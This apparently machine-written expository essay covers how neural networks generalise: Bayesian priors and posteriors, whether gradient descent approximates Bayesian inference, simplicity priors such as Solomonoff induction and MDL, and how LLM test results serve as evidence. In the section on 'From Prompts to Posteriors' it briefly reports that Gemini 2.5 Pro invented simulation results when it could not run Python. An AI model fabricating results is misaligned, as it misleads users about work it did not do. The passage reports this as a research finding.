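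A very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, because its output is a sum of many small random contributions and the central limit theorem applies. Neal showed this in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, and others later extended the result to deeper networks. The kernel of this Gaussian process is computed from the outputs of untrained networks, and it generally differs from the tangent kernel, which is computed from their gradients.

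### A smooth prior and a periodic one

Many researchers hope to use posterior uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee high uncertainty on such inputs. They imagine a learner with only two hypotheses, which disagree at every input. Data from one small region can settle which is true, and the learner is then certain everywhere, even far from the data.

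They also compared two Gaussian processes on data from a periodic function. The one with a smooth prior, the Gaussian kernel, had low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty elsewhere, so its uncertainty could flag unfamiliar inputs. The one with a prior favouring periodic functions continued the wave beyond the data with low uncertainty. We want this from a model that generalises, but it meant that the model's uncertainty could not flag those inputs as unfamiliar. On held-out data, the periodic prior gave a mean squared error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the smooth prior, although both figures varied a lot between runs.

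It is hard to see how one prior could both generalise far from the data and flag inputs there as uncertain. To generalise that far, it has to rule out most of the ways the function could continue, which removes the uncertainty.

The training data provide some evidence about which prior to use. Going by the average log probabilities that D'Angelo and Henning report, the data were about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior as under the smooth one, whereas the ratio was 1 for the choice between 13 and 15. But this is evidence only that the function repeats within the observed range. A function that repeats there and then goes flat would fit just as well, and the periodic prior leaves it out.

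With the priors that come from ordinary network designs, uncertainty can fail even as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning calculated the exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. Its uncertainty was lower for one picture of clothing than for one genuine test digit. They had picked the clothing picture with the lowest uncertainty and the digit with the highest, so the comparison shows that the ranking can fail, but not how often.

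### When the training distribution supplies the prior

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) argue in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that a network trained on an almost endless stream of fresh examples approximates the posterior of whatever process generated them, so they don't choose a prior over functions by hand. To test this, they trained small transformers on many small datasets, each generated from a randomly chosen function. Each transformer receives a dataset as its prompt and predicts the output at a new point.

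One network was trained only on sine waves and straight lines, but when the prompt contained points from a slightly sloping sine wave, its predictions followed the slope. The exact posterior does the same, because it averages over sines and lines. Howard would call this recombining familiar things, but here we can calculate in advance which combination the network should produce.

The calculation also predicts failures. Another network was trained on functions with a single step, up or down. An equal mixture of one step up and one step down would produce a bump, but the network's prediction for a bump was much too flat. Each of these two functions fits part of the data very badly, so the posterior gives them little weight. More data doesn't help, because each function also fits some of the new points badly.

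If the prior leaves out the truth altogether, more data can even make things worse. Müller and colleagues consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, according to the prior, but is actually fair. Suppose both options start out equally probable:

| Tosses, half of them heads | Posterior probability of 0.6 | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.450 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.498 |
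| 100 | 99.9% | 0.600 |

The mixture is almost exactly right after 10 tosses, but after 100 the learner is nearly certain of the less wrong option, and its prediction is worse than it was before the first toss.

This kind of posterior is undefined outside the support of the training distribution. The probability of an answer given a question is $P(x,y)/P(x)$, which is zero divided by zero for 7 + 8. Our vote between the two rules avoided this problem only because we gave probabilities to functions that were already defined on all 100 pairs, so the 0.9 didn't come from the training distribution.

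Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. For inputs in between, the output depended on the random seed. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs, the networks agreed much better. With this noise, any input can occur in training, so there is now a right answer for inputs in between. For example, an input of 0.4 is about 22,000 times as likely to be a noisy 0 as a noisy 1. But adding noise itself assumes that an input should get the same label as its nearest neighbour.

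Even where the posterior exists, the network may not approximate it well. As prompts became less probable under the training distribution, predictions moved away from the exact posterior and towards copying the nearest example. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a built-in symmetry can help outside the support. For example, a network that ignores the order of the digits can get 8 + 3 from 3 + 8, but it can't get 7 + 8 this way because training also left out 8 + 7.

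### When averaging does worse than a single network

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that averaging over many plausible networks can be much less accurate than relying on one when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They compared a Bayesian average, over networks drawn from the posterior, with a single network trained in the usual way to find the most probable weights. The average was more accurate by over 5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it scored 44%, while the single network scored 69%.

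They explain this with the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black, or zero, in every training image, so the weights that multiply them never affect a network's training predictions. Since the likelihood doesn't depend on these weights, their posterior is the same as their prior, and each network in the average has random values for them. The single network sets them to zero because its training penalises large weights. If noise makes the corners grey at test time, the single network ignores them, but the networks in the average multiply them by random numbers.

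In a linear model the random weights cancel out on average, which is why Gaussian process regression mostly avoids the problem. They don't cancel in a ReLU network, because each unit cuts off negative values. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a clean image, and a corrupted pixel adds $10w$ to its input, where $w$ is a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit's average output becomes about 4.5, whereas a network with $w=0$ still gives 1.

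The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, not just single pixels. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions with the least variation in training. This hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust. The grey speck in the corner, used earlier as an example of trivial hyperpolation, is therefore not a trivial case for these networks.

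As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It made the Bayesian average much more robust and often competitive with a group of ordinary networks, though still worse than a single network on low-contrast photographs. Using this prior means assuming that whatever stayed constant in training is irrelevant, which is right for the corner pixels. In the addition example, however, it would make the model confident, rather than uncertain, in its wrong answer of 7 for 3 + 4 + 2.

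### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

Hardly anyone trains large networks by Bayesian inference, but ordinary training might approximate it. The conjecture is that training produces a function $f$ with roughly its posterior probability, where the prior is how often a network with random weights computes $f$. If this is right, the share of trained networks that answer 15 to 7 + 8 should be roughly the same as the share that do so among random networks that get all 75 training pairs right.

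The theory supports this only under special conditions. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. With a constant step size, SGD ends up moving around an optimum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose the settings so that the distribution of the points it visits approximates the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD could sample the posterior if its noise didn't change during training and were equally strong in all directions. Real gradient noise generally doesn't meet these conditions.

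*A simple mean field model of feature learning* derives that gradient descent with suitable added noise and a penalty on large weights eventually samples from the exact posterior, but this can take a long time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that running noiseless training forever can give a different result from running noisy training forever and then reducing the noise, because training without noise can get stuck.

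Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the strong form of the conjecture "likely false" for real networks. They endorse a weaker form, in which SGD reaches each region of good solutions about as often as the region's share of the prior would suggest, but isn't Bayesian within a region. They estimate that networks that behave almost identically to a language model with 31 million parameters make up one part in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of the prior, so nobody can check the conjecture for such a model by drawing random weights.

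#### Evidence from small networks

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from Mingard and colleagues. They used SGD to train a network a million times to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, and recorded its answers on 100 test images, for which there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers. They also drew a million sets from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process. The 913 sets that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones, and their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The match was worse for the tangent kernel, whose sets of answers made up only 65.8% of the SGD results.

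Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and found that these networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Another team found that most networks that fit the data generalise about as well as SGD-trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first experiment used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more. For three networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the data increased. Training set size is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflict, though the networks were small and unusual.

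In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, that random sampling generalises worse in wider models and better in deeper ones. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), a list of open problems, still includes whether gradient descent selects the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior.

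#### Outside the training distribution

Mingard and colleagues used test images from the same source as the training images. SGD and Bayesian inference can agree on those images and disagree on others, and the results on the pixelated photographs suggest that they do. If SGD sampled from the posterior, averaging several networks trained by SGD should do about as badly on corrupted images as the Bayesian average. But Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging ten such networks did much better on most kinds of corruption.

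Under their explanation, the conjecture could still hold in some cases. SGD sets the weights of the corner pixels to zero mainly because of the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, these weights would stay at their random initial values, which are like draws from a prior. So whether SGD approximates Bayesian inference on new inputs may depend on the penalty, even though it makes little difference on familiar ones. Someone could check this on digit addition by training many networks on the 75 pairs, with and without the penalty, and comparing their predictions on the other 25 with draws from the posterior.

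### Testing language models against a known prior

Usually nobody knows the right prior, so it is hard to say how a model should have generalised. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using functions drawn from a known prior. The researchers drew 200 functions from each of four Gaussian processes, two smooth and two rough, for inputs with one to four coordinates. An LLM saw up to 49 noisy examples from a function and predicted the output at a new input. The exact posterior gives the best possible prediction at that input and can be calculated before running the LLM.

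The main models were Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their errors approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples increased, and were well below the expected error of copying the nearest example. On some functions an LLM did better than the Gaussian process after a few examples. No method can beat the exact posterior on average, so this is probably due to chance or an imperfect baseline.

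Copying the nearest example is a weak baseline here. Akata and colleagues state that the functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. If so, always answering zero would do at least as well as copying the nearest example, and even knowing the function exactly would give an average error only about 29% lower than answering zero. The LLMs' closeness to the Gaussian process is better evidence that they learned the functions, but there was little room to improve on answering zero.

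They also tried to infer the LLMs' own prior by asking which kernel made their predictions most probable. For one-dimensional inputs, this was the roughest kernel, even when the functions were smooth. But rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also looked rough by this measure. After a correction, some LLM predictions fitted smoother kernels better, although they still favoured functions that vary over short distances.

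Training can change the LLMs' prior, whatever it is. After fine-tuning on smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model's errors moved closer to those of the Gaussian process baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning tended to make its predictions for rough functions less probable, while reinforcement learning improved its predictions for both smooth and rough functions.

None of this shows that LLMs can extrapolate, because the examples and the new inputs came from the same range, 0 to 29. The same design could test extrapolation by taking all the examples from 0 to 15 and asking for a prediction at 25. For a smooth kernel with a short length scale, the right answer would be close to zero with high uncertainty. For a periodic kernel, it would continue the wave with low uncertainty.

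*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the LLM the prior explicitly. The paper generates fictional worlds with eight classes of protein, and the LLM has to calculate the probability of each class from a prompt containing the prior, the probabilities of all measurements and the results so far. In the simpler worlds, models without reasoning ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior. In harder worlds, where the calculation needs a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results when it couldn't run Python. With Python, it matched the Bayesian program.

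LLMs can apply a prior that someone gives them, but finding out what prior they start with is harder. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related future events in separate chats, the models' answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every model and law they tested. When they asked Gemini within a single chat, its answers broke these laws in only 10% of cases. Anyone predicting an LLM's generalisations from its stated prior would therefore have to specify how to ask for that prior.

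## Simplicity as a prior

Most people would answer 15 to 7 + 8 because plain addition seems simpler than addition with a cap at 13. But it is hard to say what makes one rule simpler than another, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with his "new riddle of induction". Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2031.

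The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean the same as "grue" with the two colours swapped. People who grew up with these two words would have to explain "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

Choosing a small hypothesis class doesn't solve the riddle either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that uses only the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18. A learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Both of these functions fit:

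$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

At $x=0$, $f_1$ gives 0 and $f_2$ gives 9. $f_1$ belongs to the class of straight lines $ax+b$, and $f_2$ belongs to the class of cubics $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$. Each class has 361 members.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules is not enough to justify preferring them, because finding out which kinds of rule work is itself a learning problem. However many past tasks had simple solutions, every solution to the next one remains logically possible.

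### Counting bits

One way to define simplicity precisely is by program length. We choose a programming language $U$ that can express any computation and write its programs in binary. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A simplicity prior can then give each function a probability proportional to $2^{-K_U(f)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability.

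Ray Solomonoff's prior, from 1964, applies the same idea to sequences and counts every program instead of only the shortest:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$ if we choose the program's bits by tossing a coin. The predicted probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. No algorithm can compute $M$ exactly, because we can't always tell whether a running program will ever produce more output.

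The minimum description length (MDL) principle picks a single best hypothesis instead of averaging over many. Suppose we want to send the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. We first send a hypothesis $f$, which takes $L(f)$ bits, and then use it to encode the labels. The total length is

$$L(f)+\sum_i -\log_2 P(y_i\mid x_i,f)$$

Encoding a label takes no bits if $f$ predicts it with certainty and one bit if $f$ gives it a probability of one half. MDL chooses the hypothesis with the smallest sum of $L(f)$ and the bits needed to encode the labels. This hypothesis also has the highest posterior probability under the prior $2^{-L(f)}$, because the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is the same sum.

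Plain and capped addition both predict all 75 training answers with certainty, so only their program lengths affect the odds between them. If the cap adds 10 bits to the program, the prior odds against it are $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, and the answer 15 has a probability of 99.9%. The odds of 9 to 1 in the previous section correspond to a cap that adds about 3.2 bits.

### A language with a built-in cap

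The figure of 10 bits depends on the language. In Python, plain addition is `a+b` and capped addition is `min(a+b,13)`, which is eight characters longer, or 64 bits at eight bits per character. In a language whose built-in addition stops at 13, `a+b` is the capped sum. Some processors for sound and images have an addition instruction like this, though with a higher cap. Plain addition then needs a longer program, and if it is 10 bits longer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of 13. If the language has both operations and their names are equally long, the odds are even.

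The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two languages $U$ and $V$ that can express every computation, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(f)-K_V(f)|\le c\quad\text{for every } f$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Putting it in front of a program from $V$ lets that program run in $U$, so $K_U(f)$ is at most $K_V(f)$ plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the reverse bound, and neither interpreter depends on $f$.

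For very long sequences the constant becomes negligible, because the complexity per symbol is almost the same in both languages. But with finite data the constant can determine which hypothesis MDL chooses. Each training sum is one of 19 numbers, so writing out all 75 takes about 319 bits. In a language where addition takes much more than 319 bits to describe, MDL would choose the look-up table, with zeros in the other 25 cells. More draws from the training distribution wouldn't change this, since they only repeat the same 75 answers.

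Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix a sequence first and then choose two languages, the difference between its complexity in one and in the other can be as large as we like. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity alone means very little. Any prior is a simplicity prior in some code, because a code can give its shortest descriptions to whatever is most probable under the prior.

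The choice of language can hide a lot of complexity, as a recent argument about LLMs shows. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training an LLM approximates Solomonoff's prior. Their construction makes the trained model's weights part of the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of a program. This is legitimate, but it makes the claim rather weak because, according to Sterkenburg, any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for a suitably chosen machine.

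### Does an explanation need universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think that any explanation of why general-purpose AI systems generalise needs something like Solomonoff's prior, because other theories rely on assumptions that people choose by hand and can't justify. They deal with the choice of programming language by measuring program length from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it can already use. Writing out *Hamlet* takes a long program, but a computer with internet access needs only a short command to download it. The version of Solomonoff's prior in which programs can read a store of information $q$ is written $M^q$.

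Their case rests on a guarantee that holds for any Bayesian mixture. If $\xi$ is a weighted sum of predictors $\nu_i$ with weights $w_i$, then $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ for every sequence $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu_i(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss over the whole sequence minus predictor $i$'s, where a prediction that assigned probability $P$ to the actual outcome loses $-\log_2 P$ bits. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper version for $M^q$. Up to a constant, the number of bits by which a rival can beat $M^q$ is at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in $q$, so a rival can do much better only if some of the answers were built into it.

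This guarantee is weaker outside the training distribution than it sounds. The theorem limits the total loss of a learner that sees the correct answer after each prediction, and the whole loss can fall on the first question of a new kind. Suppose that a learner gives the cap odds of 1 to 1,024, but the cap is part of the true rule. When the learner first sees that the correct answer to 7 + 8 is 13, it loses 10 bits, because it gave that answer a probability of 1/1,025. From then on it is certain of the cap and loses nothing, so the guarantee holds. But if we test it on 7 + 8 before giving it any held-out answers, it will predict 15 with 99.9% confidence.

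Sterkenburg had argued six months earlier that universal induction doesn't complete the explanation. He used Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that for any predictor of zeros and ones that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Every usable learner must therefore make restrictive assumptions that suit some situations and not others. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because no computer can run it, and a version that a computer can run loses its universal reliability.

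Sterkenburg also doubts that favouring simplicity explains why Solomonoff's ideal predictor succeeds. The predictor eventually learns every computable sequence because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight. Nonzero weights that don't favour short programs would achieve this too. On this view, advice to approximate the ideal predictor amounts to advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

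The two sides agree about a lot. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that $M^q$ is incomputable and may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Their notion of a vantage point helps with the riddle by explaining why predicting green isn't an arbitrary choice for us, since our language and science make "green" easy to express. But people who speak of grue have a vantage point too, and the theorem's guarantee applies equally to them. Sterkenburg's advice to find out which functions a particular network favours, and which data those functions suit, seems more useful for explaining why it generalises.

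### Which functions networks favour

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and about $3\times10^{38}$ possible functions. The researchers estimated a function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a common method of data compression, could compress its list of 128 outputs. The probability that the network computed a function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity.

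The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so this bias is just strong enough to stop complex functions from dominating. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing larger initial weights in networks with tanh units, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed one of them. The researchers then trained both versions on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias did much worse on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones.

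This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. However, the test inputs were the half of a small set held out from training, not a new kind of input like our 25 pairs of high digits.

Penalising large weights, as most training does, may also favour simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves this for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision $\delta$. If $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power $p$, then for functions of high complexity

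$$\min_{\theta\text{ computes }f}\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p}\approx\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}$$

For a complexity of a million bits, the right side is about 50,000. But the theorem concerns the smallest network that exists, which training may not find. The theorem also describes only the limit of very high complexity, so we can't use it to predict whether a network will prefer plain or capped addition.

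#### Tasks on which the bias hurts

Simplicity bias isn't always useful. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed this bias by replacing ReLU with activation functions (the curves that units apply to their inputs) learned for each task. The learned curves were hardly better than ReLU for image classification. They were better for many tabular datasets, for regression, and for arithmetic-like tasks such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27. Across 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single learned curve averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

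The curve learned for modular addition looked like a sine wave. This is an example of language dependence inside a network, because a repeating function is complicated when built from straight pieces but simple when built from waves. Teney and colleagues say that their better models learned more complex functions, but they measure complexity by how much a function's output goes up and down between data points. Some of those functions would count as simple in a language that included sine waves.

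The bias can also make a network rely on the wrong part of its input. In another experiment, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With a different learned curve, the networks made more use of the photograph, but to learn that curve the researchers needed images where only the photograph was informative. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a prior against simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades, since they probably rely on superficial features that will fail elsewhere.

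### Predicting which feature a network will use

Whether simplicity helps or hurts may depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use MDL to predict which feature a network will rely on, and therefore which shifts will make it fail. If a rule costs $L$ bits to describe and leaves $h$ bits to encode per label, its total cost for $N$ examples is $L+Nh$. As $N$ grows, a complex rule with a low $h$ eventually becomes cheaper than a simple rule with a high one. The switch comes at

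$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}}-h_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, suppose that colour predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 75% of the time, so that each label still takes 0.81 bits to encode, while shape predicts it perfectly. If the colour rule takes 100 bits to state and the shape rule 2,000, a learner that minimises total length switches to shape at about 2,340 examples. If colour is right 90% of the time, it switches at about 4,050. Plain and capped addition both leave zero bits per label to encode in training, so the difference between their total lengths is the same at every $N$ and the learner never switches.

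Marty and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying images of handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 and above. Each digit was coloured red or green, and the relation between colour and label was reversed between two environments. In some experiments, a column of pixels at the edge of the image also contained a watermark from a set of random patterns that differed between the environments. A network that memorised the patterns could identify which environment an image came from, and therefore which label its colour indicated.

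They studied two situations in detail:

| | Colour against shape | Shape against watermark and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 100% | 85% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | none | 50 |
| Prediction with less data | colour | shape |
| Prediction with more data | shape | watermark and colour |

In the first situation, more data should make a network more robust, because it stops relying on a colour that may mean something else in a new environment. In the second, more data should make it less robust, because a network trained on a moderate number of images uses shape, which still works in a new environment, while one trained on many more uses watermarks, which don't.

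To calculate the switching points, the researchers needed the description length of each rule. They randomly shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on more and more of the resulting data, and measured the loss on the examples that came next. The description length is the total extra loss before the network reaches its final performance:

$$L\approx\sum_i\big(\text{loss on example } i \text{ after } i-1 \text{ examples}-\text{final loss}\big)$$

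A rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. The researchers then trained new networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original images. They measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test images, and recorded the training set size at which the most important feature changed.

The predicted and observed sizes were close in absolute terms and had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings, which varied in feature reliability and number of watermarks. The networks changed over gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. In the detailed comparisons, the theory also matched the networks' accuracy on images where only the dominant feature was informative.

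The result is impressive because the description lengths came from separate training runs, each with only one informative feature. But the networks were small, and the researchers knew every feature because they had put them in the data. With real photographs, someone would first have to think of the features a network might use and find a way to isolate each one.

### Whose language?

People can use simplicity as a shared standard if they first agree on a language, which is sometimes easy. Two people could write both addition rules in several ordinary programming languages and would find the capped version longer in nearly all of them. If the shorter rule in one reasonable language were the longer rule in another, they should not use simplicity to choose between the rules. For harder problems they may not even know the program lengths, because there may always be a shorter program than the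 best one found so far.

Even a clear result in Python shows only which continuation people would consider natural. A different one may be simpler for a network, as it was for the ReLU networks with the digits and photographs. Measuring description length with the network itself, as Marty and colleagues did, is a better way to predict its behaviour. This avoids arguments about which language is natural, but both sides must be able to train the network many times.

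Outsiders can't do this for a commercial LLM, and the language would depend on what the model had already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules simpler for a model. A rule that appears thousands of times in the training text might be very simple for an LLM, however long it is in Python. The two sides would therefore need to know a good deal about an LLM's training data to say what is simple for it, and that data is often what they disagree about.

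## What a test result is evidence for

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial LLM to find out what is simple for it, so they usually have to infer what it has learned from its answers. This is Bayesian inference again, but now people do the learning and the hypotheses are about the model. Let $R$ be the claim that a model uses the general rule for a task, and $M$ the claim that it matches each question to stored patterns. After a test result $E$, the odds between the two claims are

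$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid M)}\cdot\frac{P(R)}{P(M)}$$

The likelihood ratio $P(E\mid R)/P(E\mid M)$ is the probability of the result if the model uses the rule, divided by the probability of that result if the model matches patterns.

Suppose our digit-addition model outputs 9 for 7 + 2, one of its training pairs. A model that adds would output 9, and so would a look-up table. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change, even after a thousand more correct answers on training pairs. A pair outside the training set, such as 7 + 8, is more useful. A model that adds outputs 15, while a table that fills its gaps at random from the 19 possible sums has a 1 in 19 chance of doing so. An output of 15 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of addition over the table by 19.

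### What a failure is worth

Suppose a question comes in a strange format. A rule-following model fails 40% of the time because of the format, and a pattern-matcher fails 90% of the time. A failure therefore favours pattern matching by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the testers add controls that cut the rule-following model's failures to 5%, and the pattern-matcher still fails 90% of the time, the factor rises to 18. If the two explanations were equally likely before the test, a failure raises the probability of pattern matching to 69% without the controls and 95% with them.

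| | Rule-user fails | Pattern-matcher fails | A failure favours pattern matching by | A success favours the rule by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange format | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 6 |
| With controls | 5% | 90% | 18 | 9.5 |

Without the controls, a success tells us more than a failure does.

The format is an auxiliary factor, something other than the ability under test that affects the score. To get the 40%, we average over the possible states $a$ of this factor:

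$$P(E\mid R)=\sum_a P(E\mid R,a)\,P(a\mid R)$$

If a system that uses the rule misreads the format in 37% of cases, fails in all of those, and fails in 5% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.05 ≈ 40%.

More questions in the same format may not help. If failures were independent for both kinds of model, ten in a row would favour pattern matching by a factor of $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. But if a model that misreads the format gets all ten questions wrong, a rule-user fails all ten 37% of the time. A pattern-matcher that independently fails each question 90% of the time fails all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the ten failures are almost no evidence either way.

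A control can also make the test easier for the pattern-matcher. Rewriting the question in a familiar format, for example, may make it resemble something in the training data. If that lowered the pattern-matcher's failure rate to 10%, a failure would favour pattern matching by a factor of only 2, even though the rule-user now fails just 5% of the time.

### Auxiliary factors and construct validity

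Psychologists call the ability a test is supposed to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures that ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can lack construct validity. It can leave out part of the construct, as a test of addition does if it uses only the 75 training pairs. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, which is hard to detect because an irrelevant factor may raise scores as well as lower them.

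Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a famous case of inflated scores. Clever Hans was a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and a 1904 investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading faces to know when to stop tapping. His earlier successes were about equally probable whether he was calculating or reading faces, so it took tests like Pfungst's to tell the two explanations apart.

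In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) concentrate on lowered scores. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in LLMs:

- An extra task, such as having to say which of two sentences is more grammatical. Small models often do better if researchers simply compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.
- Too little computation, as when a model must answer at once without writing out intermediate steps.
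- Interference inside the network. Small transformers trained on modular addition can learn a general method while memorised answers still spoil their test scores.

Interference means that $R$ and $M$ are not strict alternatives, because one network can contain both the rule and the table. A tester may need to ask which one produces the answer to a particular kind of question.

Splitting text into tokens can cause similar problems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares an LLM's trouble with the letters in "strawberry" to a problem of perception, because the model may receive the word as three chunks rather than as single letters.

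Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily infer a lack of ability from an LLM's failure but won't infer an ability from its success. If the numbers in the table are realistic for tests without controls, that practice is backwards. But a defender of LLMs can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, just as a sceptic can declare any failure to be outside the distribution, so the defender's explanation deserves weight only if someone tests it separately.

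Researchers have tried to infer what benchmarks measure from how scores on them correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early attempt by Burnell and others, who explained 29 LLMs' scores on 34 tasks by three underlying abilities. Their statistical model fit the data less well than social scientists usually accept, which they had expected with so few LLMs.

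### The case for looking inside

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses this framework to argue that behaviour is weaker evidence about LLMs than about people. The argument has six premises:

1. Nobody observes an ability directly. We infer it from performance, using prior probabilities for the strategies a system might use, the probability of the result under each strategy, and an average over auxiliary factors.
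2. For people, cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary biology provide strong priors that leave few plausible strategies.
3. Researchers also know a good deal about how attention, motivation and working memory affect people's scores.
4. For LLMs, researchers have only weak priors about which strategies training produces.
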